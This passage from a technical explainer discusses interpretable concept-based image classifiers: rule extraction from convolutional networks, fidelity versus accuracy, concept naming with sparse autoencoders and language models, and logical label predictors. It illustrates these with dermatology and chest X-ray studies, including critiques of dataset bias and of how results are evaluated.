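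Townsend and colleagues tested ERIC on photographs of five kinds of road, taken three at a time. In the best case (desert road, forest road and street), the network classified 94.7% of test images correctly and the rules 90.3%. The 25 rules had 127 conditions in total and used 33 of the layer's 512 filters. In the worst case (driveway, forest road and street), the network classified 90.9% correctly and the rules 69.6%. Over the ten combinations, the rules were on average 9.5 percentage points less accurate than the network. When the researchers extracted rules for several layers and chained them together, accuracy fell further and the number of conditions grew exponentially.

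### Fidelity and accuracy

An extracted rule set can be wrong about the image or wrong about the network. Researchers therefore measure its accuracy and its fidelity separately. If $r(x)$ is the rules' answer, $m(x)$ the network's answer and $y$ the true label, then

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf 1_{r(x_i)=y_i},\qquad \text{fidelity}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf 1_{r(x_i)=m(x_i)}.$$

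Fidelity measures how often the rules agree with the network, whether or not the network is right. ERIC's network misclassified an image of a forest road with few trees as a desert road. The rules made the same error because they detected grass but no trees, so this image lowers their accuracy but raises their fidelity.

Ngan, Garcez and Townsend (2022), in *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied ERIC to a network that sorted photographs of faces into male and female. The network was right 93.0% of the time and the rules 87.3%, with a fidelity of 91.1%. With only two classes, exactly one of the two is right whenever the network and the rules disagree. If all three figures come from the same images, then the network was right and the rules wrong on 7.3% of all images, and the reverse was true on 1.6%.

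Whether fidelity or accuracy matters depends on what the rules are for. If the network still makes the diagnoses and the rules only explain them, low fidelity means many of the explanations are false. If the rules replace the last part of the network, they describe their own decisions exactly, and the drawback is lost accuracy. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) argues that training a continuous network and approximating it by rules always leaves an "irreducible fidelity gap", and proposes networks that can be read directly as formulas. But the gap can be very small in practice, as Ngan and colleagues found with chest X-rays.

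### Rules with exceptions

*NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) replaces everything after the network's last convolutional layer with the rules. The result is a self-explaining model with a Boolean layer, although the original network was not trained to have one.

Their threshold for each filter depends on the spread of its activations as well as their average:

$$\theta_k=0.6\,\bar a_k+0.7\,s_k,$$

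where $a_k$ is the size of the feature map (the square root of the sum of its squared values), $\bar a_k$ is the average of $a_k$ over the training images and $s_k$ is its standard deviation. For a filter with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, the threshold is 8.8. If the standard deviation is 8, it rises to 11.6.

The rule learner, FOLD-SE-M, writes rules that hold by default but have exceptions, such as "it flies if it is a bird, unless it is a penguin". It looks for conditions that cover many examples of a class and few others. If a rule still covers some examples outside the class, the learner swaps the roles of the two groups and learns a rule for the exceptions, which can have exceptions of their own. A typical result is "bathroom if there is a bathtub and no bed, unless exception 1 applies", with another rule that defines exception 1.

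Padalkar and colleagues also retrained the networks with Elite BackProp, a method that ties each class to a few filters that respond strongly. Like the retraining that polarises units, this makes a network easier to read in Boolean terms. The table gives fidelity, accuracy and the total number of conditions in the rules, with the ordinary network's accuracy in the second column.

| Task | Network | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | NeSyFOLD, retrained |
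|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 97% | 89% / 89% / 52 | 93% / 92% / 28 | 93% / 92% / 12 |
| 3 kinds of room | 94% | 82% / 81% / 118 | 85% / 84% / 49 | 87% / 86% / 16 |
| 5 kinds of room | 85% | 65% / 63% / 171 | 67% / 64% / 131 | 70% / 67% / 30 |
| 10 kinds of room | 70% | 39% / 36% / 208 | 46% / 42% / 131 | 49% / 44% / 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 73% / 73% / 626 | 75% / 75% / 418 | 85% / 85% / 99 |

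NeSyFOLD's rules were shorter and slightly more faithful than ERIC's. The comparison is indirect because ERIC's code is proprietary, so Padalkar and colleagues took its results from earlier papers. With both methods, the loss grew quickly with the number of classes. For ten kinds of room, the rules disagreed with the network more often than they agreed with it, so they would be useless for explaining its decisions. The results are much better with only two or three classes, as in many diagnostic tasks.

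NeSyFOLD also names the filters automatically. It takes the ten images that activate a filter most and keeps the region of each that the feature map highlights. It then uses outlines that people have drawn around every object in the scenes to calculate what share of the highlighted pixels belongs to each object. If cabinets score 0.5, doors 0.4 and drawers 0.1, and the name includes every object within 0.1 of the top score, the filter is named "cabinets, door". An object that fills most of the highlighted region will give the filter its name even if the filter responded to something small inside it.

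To check the names, the researchers looked at correctly classified test images and counted a name as right if at least one of its objects was visible in the highlighted region. Wider margins unsurprisingly gave better results, because a name that lists four objects has more chances to be right than a name that lists one. The longer name also conveys less.

### A faithful rule about greyness

In medicine, Ngan and colleagues obtained the closest match between rules and networks. They used ERIC on networks that detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) or COVID-19 in chest X-rays, trained with Elite BackProp. Rules with at most three conditions were enough:

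| Condition | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 95.4% | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| COVID-19 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

These are averages over several training runs on small sets, with only 80 validation images for pleural effusion.

The filters were hard to name without medical training, so the researchers averaged each filter's response over the ten images that activated it most. This gave one heat map per filter, which is meaningful because the lungs and heart are in roughly the same place in every X-ray. They then grouped similar maps and matched the groups to parts of the chest, such as the diaphragm or the space around the heart. For pleural effusion, 66% of the maps fell into a group with no clear location.

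One rule for COVID-19 required haziness around the lower spine, haziness at the outer edge of the lungs, and a certain value from one of the filters without a location. The researchers compared the images that activated this filter most and least, and worked out that it measured how grey the image was. The COVID-19 images came from a different collection from the healthy ones, so greyness could have indicated the source of the image instead of the disease.

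The rules had 99.7% fidelity to the network, so they reproduced its shortcut as well as its sound reasons. The shortcut was not apparent from this figure or from the 98.6% accuracy. Someone found it only by working out what the filter responded to.

### Names from two million classes

NeSyFOLD can only use names that appear in its outlined images. In *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) instead took their names from a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. They trained a network to recognise ten types of scene, with 86% validation accuracy, and tried to name the 64 units in its last hidden layer.

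For each unit, they collected the images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum (the positive set) and those that activated it to at most 20% (the negative set). People had already listed the objects in each image, and the researchers matched these objects to classes in the hierarchy. A logic program then searched for a description that fits the positive images but not the negative ones. This is concept induction. Its score, coverage, is the share of all these images that a description $E$ sorts correctly:

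$$\text{coverage}(E)=\frac{|\{p\in P: E \text{ fits } p\}|+|\{q\in N: E \text{ does not fit } q\}|}{|P\cup N|},$$

where $P$ is the positive set and $N$ the negative set. Because the program reasons by explicit logic, a person can trace why it chose a name.

Dalal and colleagues tested each name on new pictures. They searched Google Images for the name, and considered it confirmed if at least 80% of the results activated the unit. The other columns below show coverage and how often the unit responded to pictures found with other names. (One caption defines a response as at least 80% of the unit's maximum, but the figures match a later table that counts any activation above zero.)

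| Name | Coverage | Responds to matching pictures | Responds to other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open fireplace and coffee table | 99.2% | 89% | 16% |
| Crosswalk | 99.4% | 89% | 29% |
| Building | 99.7% | 89% | 72% |
| Central reservation (of a road) | 98.6% | 96% | 85% |
| Paper towels and jar | 99.9% | 0% | 1% |

Coverage barely predicted which names would survive. One reason is that it can be high for a name that fits hardly any images, just as concept accuracy can be high for a rare finding.

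Confirmation is also a weak test, because it doesn't take the last column into account. "Central reservation" was confirmed even though the unit responded to 85% of unrelated pictures. A higher threshold reduces these false positives, since only 20% of unrelated pictures activated the unit to more than 40% of its maximum, and only 3% to more than 60%. But it can also miss some real central reservations. The name was chosen without using images with middling activations, yet a Boolean predicate must assign those images a 0 or a 1 too.

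Concept induction produced confirmed names for 20 of the 50 units that ever responded. CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to match units to common English words, produced 8. The language model GPT-4, given lists of the objects in the images, produced 27, and people found its names easier to understand. However, many of them were broad, such as "Kitchen", "Bathroom" and "Street Scene", and close to the scene types that the network was trained to recognise. Broad names are easier to confirm, but a name that only repeats the scene type does not explain why the network classified an image as that type.

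### Several meanings, or no name

A unit that responds to many unrelated pictures may not have a single meaning. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that networks often represent more features than they have units, by spreading each feature over many units. This is called superposition, and it makes individual units polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

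Suppose a unit in a mole classifier responds to either streaks or hair, so an accurate label for it is "streaks or hair". On a hairy mole without streaks, its value of 1 is correct, but a rule that treats 1 as a sign of melanoma would count the hair as evidence. A dermatologist can't fix this by changing the value, because 0 would mean the mole has no hair and 1 would imply that it has streaks. A value of 0 still rules out both features, but when the value is 1, the doctor has to check which one the unit detected.

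Combinations of units can be more specific than single units. Dalal and colleagues found two units that both responded to pillows. If activation above 20% of the maximum counts as a response, one unit responded to 28% of pictures without pillows and the other to 24%, but only 10% of these pictures activated both. A rule that requires both units would therefore produce fewer false positives, but someone has to find the right pair. There are 2,016 possible pairs among 64 units, and the researchers examined only groups of units whose names were already related.

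Other units have a consistent meaning that nobody can put into words. Townsend and colleagues called one filter "TreesMisc" because they couldn't tell what the forest pictures that activated it most strongly had in common. Removing such units can reduce accuracy. When Ngan and colleagues switched off the filters without a clear location, accuracy fell noticeably for pleural effusion but hardly at all for COVID-19. Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2024), in *From explanation to intervention*, later reported that they could remove filters without a clinical meaning and maintain the model's performance.

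A unit that no one can name might also represent a newly discovered concept. Townsend and colleagues suggest that people may need new words for some of these units. In chess, researchers have already extracted concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. But a new concept is of little use to a doctor who has to justify a diagnosis until someone has described it and tested it on patients.

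### Sparse autoencoders

If features are spread over many units, researchers can search for directions instead, meaning weighted combinations of units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such directions without labels. It turns a layer's activations $a$ into a list of feature strengths $h$, then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_E^\top(a-b)+b_E\big),\qquad \hat a=W_D^\top h+b.$$

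ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and the matrices $W_E$ and $W_D$ and the offsets $b$ and $b_E$ are learned. Training minimises

$$\|a-\hat a\|_2^2+\lambda\|h\|_1,$$

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises the total strength of the features.

A layer with two units shows why the second term separates meanings. Suppose streaks produce the activations (1, 0), a blue-white veil produces (0, 1) and hair produces (0.71, 0.71). Both units are polysemantic, because hair activates both. For a picture with only hair, the autoencoder could rebuild the activations as 0.71 of streaks plus 0.71 of veil, a total strength of 1.42, or as 1 of hair. The second option has a lower penalty, so training favours a separate feature for hair.

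### A bottleneck from the network's own features

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step method that uses sparse autoencoders to convert an ordinary classifier into a concept bottleneck model.

1. They train a sparse autoencoder on the network's last hidden layer and discard features that are rarely active.
2. For each remaining feature, they show the language model GPT-4.1 ten images that activate it strongly and ten that don't. GPT-4.1 proposes a name, which may not be the name of a class. The program merges names that mean nearly the same thing.
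3. GPT-4.1 marks each concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images, half of which activate the feature.
4. They freeze the original network, train a new layer to predict these marks, and train a linear classifier to predict the class from the new layer's outputs.

The third step exists because a name is only a guess about what a feature does. If the researchers had used the features directly, a wrong name would have produced a false explanation. Instead, they train new units to match the name, as with supervised labels. The drawback is that the finished model no longer uses the network's own features, only units trained on GPT-4.1's interpretation of them. The concepts are also soft, since the classifier receives logits.

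The classifier uses few concepts for each decision. MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* describes a limit of five, but five is an average. De Santis and colleagues define a concept's contribution as the absolute value of its logit times its weight, and count how many of the largest contributions make up 95% of the total. For one melanoma, the contributions were:

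| Concept | Contribution | Running share |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular dark blotches, asymmetric borders | 5.00 | 66% |
| No uniform pigmentation with smooth borders | 1.03 | 80% |
| Blue-white veil | 0.76 | 90% |
| Clustered dots and globules | 0.75 | nearly 100% |
| No scattered light brown pigmentation | 0.03 | 100% |

If the other 68 contributions are negligible, the count for this image is four. The researchers adjust the classifier until the average count over all images and classes is five. Individual decisions can need more than five concepts, and the skin model as a whole uses 47.

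The table compares the result with the original network and with three earlier kinds of concept model. The skin images show seven types of lesion, some much rarer than others, so the table also gives balanced accuracy, which counts every type equally.

| Task | Original network | New model, 5 concepts | New model, 5 to 30 concepts | Best earlier model, 5 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.7% | 73.7% | 74.2% | 69.1% |
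| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 64.6% |
| Skin lesions, balanced | 75.4% | 70.1% | 71.5% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet (everyday photographs) | 76.2% | 72.2% | 73.6% | 62.2% |

With five concepts, accuracy is 3.0 points below the original network's for birds and 6.6 points below for skin lesions, or roughly 100 extra mistakes on about 1,500 skin images. The fourth column averages results across six limits on the number of concepts, between 5 and 30, and shows gaps of 2.5 points for birds and 3.9 for skin lesions. The autoencoder's reconstructions preserved about 98% of the network's accuracy on birds and 96% on skin lesions, so much of the loss probably comes from the later steps.

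It is less certain how well the concepts match their names. On the skin images, the new units predicted GPT-4.1's marks with an AUC of 81%, and 67% for the worst tenth of concepts. But the marks may be wrong, and there were no expert labels for skin to check them against. On birds, GPT-4.1 agreed with human annotations 69% of the time when it saw 25 images at once, and 74% when it saw them one by one. Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the human annotations, which were made by non-experts. GPT-4.1 also named a few skin features after skin tone, probably because it misread the highlighting meant to show where the feature was active.

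The researchers also replaced the bird concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza", which GPT-4.1 looked for in the images. Real concepts gave better accuracy when each decision used three to five concepts on average. With about ten or more, the random phrases did about as well, so accuracy in that range is not evidence that the concept names mean anything.

The results also depend on the quality of the naming model. Replacing GPT-4.1 with an open model made names more generic, reduced the number of skin concepts from 73 to 38, and lowered accuracy with five concepts to 67.3% on skin and 56.8% on ImageNet. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses a similar method but adds a filter in which a language model scores the proposed concepts and discards those that are not visible, do not help to tell classes apart, or describe the background. The filter removes bad names, but it can't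 detect when a feature responds to something other than what its name describes.

### Language models

Researchers use the same tools to study language models, where the features are properties of text. *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes Gemma Scope, an open collection of sparse autoencoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 2 model. These autoencoders do not form a Boolean concept layer, because their features have graded strengths. Gemma 2 also produces its answers without using the autoencoders, so any explanation based on their features is post-hoc.

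*NEUROLOGIC* (2025) is closer to Boolean predicates. It applies thresholds to hidden units and learns logical rules for each class at each layer. Its code works on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, using the part that summarizes the whole input for classification. The method therefore doesn't depend on image filters, but its predicates still need names.

Transcoders go further than autoencoders by imitating what a layer does, so they can replace it. In an example from Sawant and Krejčí, a sentence about Michael Jordan activates one feature for the man and another for sport, which together activate a feature for a discussion of basketball. A model whose original layers are replaced with transcoders computes its answer through these features. But, like the rules extracted from image classifiers, the features explain the original model only to the extent that the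 two models behave alike.

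## How Boolean concepts are combined into a diagnosis

A label predictor turns a model's Boolean concepts into a diagnosis, regardless of how the model obtained them. If the label predictor is a neural network with hidden layers, a doctor can read the concepts but can't see how they led to the diagnosis.

Suppose such a network receives 22 skin findings and classifies a lesion with an ulcer and visible blood vessels as malignant. A dermatologist can set "ulcer" to 0 and see whether the answer changes. This shows her how the ulcer affected the diagnosis of this lesion, but an ulcer might affect the next patient's diagnosis differently. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls such models interpretable only locally. Nobody can establish how they will diagnose every possible patient before a hospital starts using them.

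The seven-point checklist has 128 patterns, so someone could print an opaque label predictor's answer for each one. With 22 findings, a computer can still list the answers for all 4.2 million patterns, but the list would be too long for a person to read.

An opaque label predictor may not be more accurate than a linear one. *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) compared a linear layer with small neural networks for separating benign from malignant skin lesions. The researchers trained them on Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of photographs from online atlases, and tested them on Diverse Dermatology Images, a separate set of 656 photographs. The linear layer had an average F1 of 58% to 59% on the test set, and the networks 52% to 56%. Pang and colleagues suspect that the networks overfitted.

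Label predictors differ in what a person can inspect:

| Label predictor | For one image | For the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse linear layer | Each concept's contribution to the score | One list of weights |
| Decision tree | One path of questions and answers | The full tree |
| Entropy-based network | A formula for that image's findings | A combined formula that approximates the network |
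| Deep Concept Reasoner | The rule written for that image | A collection of rules from the training images |
| Learned AND/OR layers | The rules that fired, with their weights | All the rules, with their weights |

### Linear layers and decision trees

A linear layer, which computes a weighted sum of the concepts, is so common that *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) includes it in its definition of a concept bottleneck model. The layer is sparse if most of its weights are zero. Daneshjou and colleagues trained one on 22 SkinCon concepts and published these weights:

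| Towards malignant | Weight | Towards benign | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulcer | 1.190 | Patch | −0.960 |
| Telangiectasia | 1.022 | Pustule | −0.836 |
| Black | 0.746 | Scar | −0.711 |
| Purple | 0.489 | Dome-shaped | −0.130 |
| Friable (tears and bleeds easily) | 0.307 | | |

Their model used graded concept scores, but the arithmetic is easier to follow with 0s and 1s. An ulcer and a scar together would add 1.190 − 0.711 = 0.479 to the score for malignancy. Because the layer is linear, a scar always subtracts 0.711, whatever else is in the picture. A scar can't lower the score on its own but raise it beside an ulcer, unless someone adds "ulcer beside a scar" as a separate concept.

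In a decision tree, each question can depend on the earlier answers. But a tree needs many branches to count findings. As a linear rule, the seven-point checklist needs only seven weights and a threshold. A tree that checks the three major findings first and stops as soon as the outcome is certain has 28 end points, some of them seven questions deep. Debot and colleagues add that trees are not differentiable, so errors in the diagnosis can't help train the concept predictor.

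### Entropy-based logic explanations

Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, let a neural network make the diagnosis but push it to use few concepts. For each class, they measure the relevance $\gamma_j$ of concept $j$ by adding up the absolute weights on its connections to the next layer. A softmax turns these relevances into shares:

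$$\alpha_j=\frac{e^{\gamma_j/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{\gamma_l/\tau}},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the concepts compete. The network receives each concept multiplied by its share and divided by the largest share.

For melanoma, suppose the relevances are 3.0 for an atypical network, 2.8 for streaks and 0.5 for blotches. At a temperature of 1, the shares are 0.53, 0.43 and 0.04. Dividing by the largest gives 1, 0.82 and 0.08, so blotches hardly affect the rest of the network. Training also penalises the entropy of the shares,

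$$H=-\sum_j\alpha_j\ln\alpha_j,$$

which is 0.84 here. It would be 1.10 if all three concepts mattered equally and 0 if only one mattered. The researchers found that the more usual penalty on the size of the weights did not suppress irrelevant concepts strongly enough.

To extract a formula, the program drops every concept whose scaled share is below 0.5 and rounds the others to 0 or 1. It then records the neural network's output for each image in a truth table. If the neural network returns "melanoma" for a lesion with an atypical network but no streaks, the formula for that lesion is "atypical network and not streaks". The program joins the most common formulas with "or" until adding another no longer improves accuracy on a validation set. A standard algorithm then shortens the result, for example by reducing "(person and nose) or (not person and nose)" to "nose".

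The formula uses concept values rounded to 0 or 1, but the network uses the unrounded values. Two images with concept values of (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9) both round to (0, 1), yet the network could classify them differently. The formula also leaves out the small effect that blotches still have. So, as with rules extracted from finished networks, someone has to measure how often the formula and the network agree.

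### A new rule for every image

*Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) describes the Deep Concept Reasoner, which represents each concept by a vector and a truth value between 0 and 1. For each class, one small network uses the vectors to select the relevant concepts, and a second determines whether each of these should be present or absent. The model then applies the resulting rule to the truth values alone.

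In the paper's example, a fruit is soft and yellow but not round. For the class "banana", the networks mark "soft" as irrelevant, "round" as a concept that should be absent and "yellow" as one that should be present. The rule is "yellow and not round", which the fruit satisfies, so the answer is "banana". With graded values, "and" takes the minimum, so if "yellow" were 0.7 and "not round" 0.9, the answer would be 0.7.

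A reader can check that the rule fits the image but can't see why the model produced it. Another fruit with the same truth values could get a different rule. For an overview, the researchers round the rules from the training images and join them with "or", but they acknowledge the result may not match the model's exact reasoning.

The Reasoner's AUC was up to about 25 percentage points higher than that of linear layers and trees trained on truth values. The gain was largest on tasks where the vectors held information missing from the truth values. Since the model applies its rules only to truth values, the extra information must have affected the answer through the choice of rule.

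Debot and colleagues prove how far this can go. In their own model, a neural network selects one rule per image from a fixed rulebook. Suppose the rulebook contains only these rules:

- Always answer yes.
- Answer yes if every concept is present.
- Answer yes if every concept is absent.

The network can answer yes by selecting the rule "always". It can answer no by selecting "every concept is present" if at least one concept is absent, and "every concept is absent" otherwise. It can therefore give any answer to any image, whatever the concepts are, while still displaying a valid rule. To discourage this, training favours rules that resemble the findings in the images to which the model applies them.

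A fixed rulebook still has the advantage that experts can add or edit rules, and software can prove statements about the whole model that hold whichever rule the network selects, such as "it never answers 'apple' when 'blue' is present". However, *CLMN* (2025), which adapts the Reasoner's design to text, argues that a classifier based on the learned rules alone would perform badly because it would make too little use of the other features.

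### The Concept Rule Learner

The Concept Rule Learner of Gao and colleagues applies the same rules to every image and gives them only 0s and 1s. It is a chain of four functions:

$$\hat y=f\big(r(q(g(x)))\big).$$

The concept predictor $g$ gives each concept a probability, and the binariser $q$ turns the probabilities into 0s and 1s. The logical layers $r$ determine which rules are true, and $f$ adds up the weights of the true rules.

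Each logical layer contains AND nodes and OR nodes. A matrix $W$ of 0s and 1s records which inputs each node uses. For inputs $n_j$, the nodes compute

$$a_i=\bigwedge_{j:\,W_{ij}=1} n_j,\qquad b_i=\bigvee_{j:\,W'_{ij}=1} n_j,$$

where $W'$ is the matrix for the OR nodes. The next layer receives the outputs of both kinds of node, so it can build nested rules such as "(ulcer or telangiectasia) and crust". The formulas contain no "not", so the absence of a finding can count only indirectly, when a rule fails to fire.

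For training, the researchers also use smooth versions of the nodes, with weights $w_j$ between 0 and 1. The AND version contains the same product as the rule networks trained with random binarisation:

$$\mathrm{Conj}=P\Big(\prod_j\big(1-w_j(1-n_j)\big)\Big),\qquad \mathrm{Disj}=1-P\Big(\prod_j(1-w_jn_j)\Big),$$

with $P(x)=1/(1-\ln x)$.

With binary inputs and weights, these formulas give exactly AND and OR. In the blood-cell task, the learned rules associate lymphocytes with a round nucleus and a high ratio of nucleus to cytoplasm. As an AND node that ignores pink granules, this gives:

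| Input | Value $n_j$ | Weight $w_j$ | $1-w_j(1-n_j)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| High nucleus-to-cytoplasm ratio | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Round nucleus | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pink granules | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The product is 1, and $P(1)=1$, so the node fires. If the nucleus were not round, the second factor would be $1-1\times(1-0)=0$. The product would then be 0, and $P$ approaches 0 as its input does. The factor for pink granules is 1 whether or not they are present, because its weight is 0.

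The function $P$ helps when the weights are still between 0 and 1. If a node has 22 inputs and every factor is 0.5, the product is about 0.0000002, and the gradients nearly vanish. $P$ raises the product to 0.06.

In each training step, the program computes the diagnosis with the exact layers and measures its error. It then backpropagates the error through the smooth layers, using the straight-through estimator to pass the gradient through the binariser. The loss also includes the concept errors and a small penalty on the logical layers' weights to control how complex the rules become.

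Each rule has one weight per class. A rule that fires adds its weights to the class scores, and the class with the highest score is the diagnosis. For example, if the nucleus is round and large compared with the rest of the cell, the lymphocyte rule raises the score for lymphocyte, but the diagnosis may still be a different class because other rules may outweigh this one.

### Familiar and unfamiliar photographs

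Gao and colleagues trained their models on benign and malignant lesions from Fitzpatrick17k, then tested them on held-out images from the same collection and on DDI, which they had not used for training. The ± figures are standard deviations or similar measures of spread between runs. The last two columns are estimates based on accuracy, F1 and the number of lesions of each type.

| Model | Fitzpatrick17k accuracy | DDI accuracy | DDI F1 | Cancers found (DDI) | Benign lesions cleared (DDI) |
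|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft concepts | 76.4% ± 3.5 | 62.4% ± 4.1 | 57.5% | 55% | 65% |
| Plain hard concepts | 73.5% ± 2.9 | 63.8% ± 2.4 | 57.0% | 46% | 70% |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | 75.1% ± 2.1 | 62.2% ± 4.1 | 57.5% | 55% | 65% |
| Concept Rule Learner | 76.0% ± 3.1 | 73.5% ± 2.4 | 63.4% | 40% | 85% |
| Always "benign" | about 50% | 73.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 100% |

On Fitzpatrick17k, the four models' ranges overlap, so the experiment does not show that any of them is better than the others. On blood cells, all four were between 98.2% and 98.9% accurate.

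On DDI, the rule learner's accuracy was 11 percentage points higher than the soft model's, but its F1 was only 6 points higher, mainly because DDI has far more benign lesions than malignant ones (485 and 171, according to *DermDiff*, 2025). A model that always returned "benign" would be right 73.9% of the time, slightly more often than the rule learner. The same model would be right only about 50% of the time on Fitzpatrick17k, which has 2,234 benign and 2,263 malignant images, according to Groh (2021) in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*.

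F1 is harder to inflate in this way if it averages the scores for the two classes, as it does in Pang and colleagues' study of the same task. If F1 was averaged that way here too, the rule learner found about 40% of cancers, compared with 55% for the soft model, but correctly identified more benign lesions. Its balanced accuracy would be about 63%, compared with 60% for the soft model. These estimates are rough because the published scores are averages over several trained models. Still, they suggest that much of the gain in accuracy came from answering "benign" more often, which is dangerous in a cancer test.

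The rules may explain the shift. Gao and colleagues show rules that associate telangiectasia, ulcer and crust with malignancy. Daneshjou and colleagues labelled these findings in only 5, 13 and 53 of the DDI images, so at least 100 of the 171 malignant lesions have none of them. If the model relied mainly on such rules, it would miss many cancers.

Gao and colleagues' more favourable explanation is that logical rules remain valid when the source of the images changes. Testing this would require measuring how well each model ranks lesions, regardless of its threshold for calling a lesion malignant. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues, 2021), for example, one of the three networks tested on an early version of DDI had the highest AUC, 0.65, but an F1 of only 0.08, because its threshold made it call most lesions benign. A peer reviewer of Gao and colleagues'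 paper asked for precision and recall for the same reason. Another objected that a single unfamiliar dataset was not enough to support broad conclusions.

The two collections also differ in the quality of their diagnoses. Biopsies confirmed every diagnosis in DDI, but not the cancers in Fitzpatrick17k. Since doctors don't usually biopsy lesions that are clearly harmless, DDI contains many ambiguous cases. Fitzpatrick17k also contains near-duplicates. Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) removed them in *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, leaving 2,217 of the 3,230 annotated images. Gao and colleagues do not mention removing duplicates. If copies of the same photograph ended up in both the training and test images, the Fitzpatrick17k scores are too high and the falls in accuracy on DDI look too large.

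### How many rules a person can read

The number of rules is a poor guide to how readable a model is. The seven-point checklist is equivalent to 19 AND rules: three pairs of major findings, twelve pairs of a major and a minor finding, and four sets of three minor findings. Doctors can use it because one sentence summarises all 19 rules, which would be much harder to remember if they were unrelated.

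The Concept Rule Learner has two logical layers of 256 nodes each, so it can learn hundreds of rules. Gao and colleagues don't report how many rules their models learned or how long they were. One peer reviewer criticised the lack of a quantitative measure of interpretability.

For a single image, a doctor needs to read only the rules that fired. But rules that overlap can be misleading when read separately. Take three made-up rules and their weights for "malignant":

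- Ulcer: +0.8
- Ulcer and crust: −0.5
- Ulcer or telangiectasia: +0.4

An ulcer on its own adds 1.2 to the score for malignancy. It adds 0.7 if there is already a crust, and 0.8 if there is already telangiectasia. Someone who read only the second rule would think that an ulcer with a crust was a good sign, although together they still add 0.7. With hundreds of overlapping rules, nobody could work out the effect of an ulcer by reading the list.

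Other designs control the length or number of rules directly. In the entropy-based method, a heavier penalty leaves fewer concepts in each formula. The Deep Concept Reasoner has a setting that makes its rules simpler or more complex, though its designers warn that rules get long when separating two classes takes many concepts. In Debot and colleagues' model, the researcher chooses the number of rules in advance.

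Because the concepts are Boolean, a program could run the Concept Rule Learner's rules on all 4.2 million combinations of 22 findings and list every case in which adding an ulcer makes a lesion look less malignant. A dermatologist would then have to judge only those cases.

### Medical knowledge or a regularity of the dataset

Some learned rules agree with textbooks. Telangiectasia is common in basal cell carcinoma, and cancerous skin is more likely to ulcerate. But training rewards a rule for fitting the images, whether or not it is medically sound. For example, Daneshjou and colleagues' linear layer has a weight of −0.711 for scars, which makes them a sign of a benign lesion. Yet skin cancers can come back beside the scar from an earlier operation, and some rare cancers look like scars. The researchers think the layer learned this weight because their dataset contained few such cases.

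Even a sensible rule can depend on which patients the dataset leaves out. Gao and colleagues used only images of benign and malignant growths, which excludes the 12,080 Fitzpatrick17k images that Groh lists as non-neoplastic, such as rashes. *DermKG* (2026) reports that 65.1% of the images with SkinCon labels show inflammatory conditions. "An ulcer counts towards malignant" may be a good rule for a patient with a growth, but it isn't marked as limited to growths and could raise a false alarm for a patient whose leg ulcer comes from poor circulation.

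Rules can also depend on skin tone without including it as a concept. Li and colleagues compared SkinCon labels for images of the same disease on dark and light skin. The odds that the annotator had marked redness were 0.17 times as high on dark skin as on light skin, while the odds were 6.2 times as high for dark patches and 4.5 times as high for pale patches. A concept model trained on these labels learned the same pattern, with an odds ratio of 0.25 for redness. Rounding its outputs to 0 or 1 lowered that ratio to 0.17, the same as in the labels. A rule that requires redness would therefore be satisfied less often on dark skin, even for patients with the same disease.

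The researchers suspect that annotators missed redness on dark skin, where it is harder to see, but they couldn't confirm this. The differences in pigmentation may be partly real, because inflammation more often leaves dark patches on darker skin. The rule shown on the screen looks the same in either case.

One remedy is to build medical knowledge into the label predictor. Pang and colleagues asked a pathologist to rank how important each concept is for recognising each type of blood cell. During training, they removed one concept at a time and measured how much the predicted probability changed. The loss rewarded large changes for important concepts and small changes for unimportant ones. On two unfamiliar sets of blood-cell images, average F1 rose from 66.3% to 70.5% and from 54.5% to 58.4%. With random rankings, the averages were 67.4% and 52.7%, which suggests that the pathologist's knowledge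 helped, although the confidence intervals overlap.

*Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (Ma and Gilhuijs, 2026) starts the label predictor from clinical priors for breast and lung images instead of random weights. This was the main reason its model detected concepts better. *DermKG* goes further by including expert-written rules that link findings to skin diseases. Expert rules can be wrong too, but doctors can check them against evidence from outside the training set.

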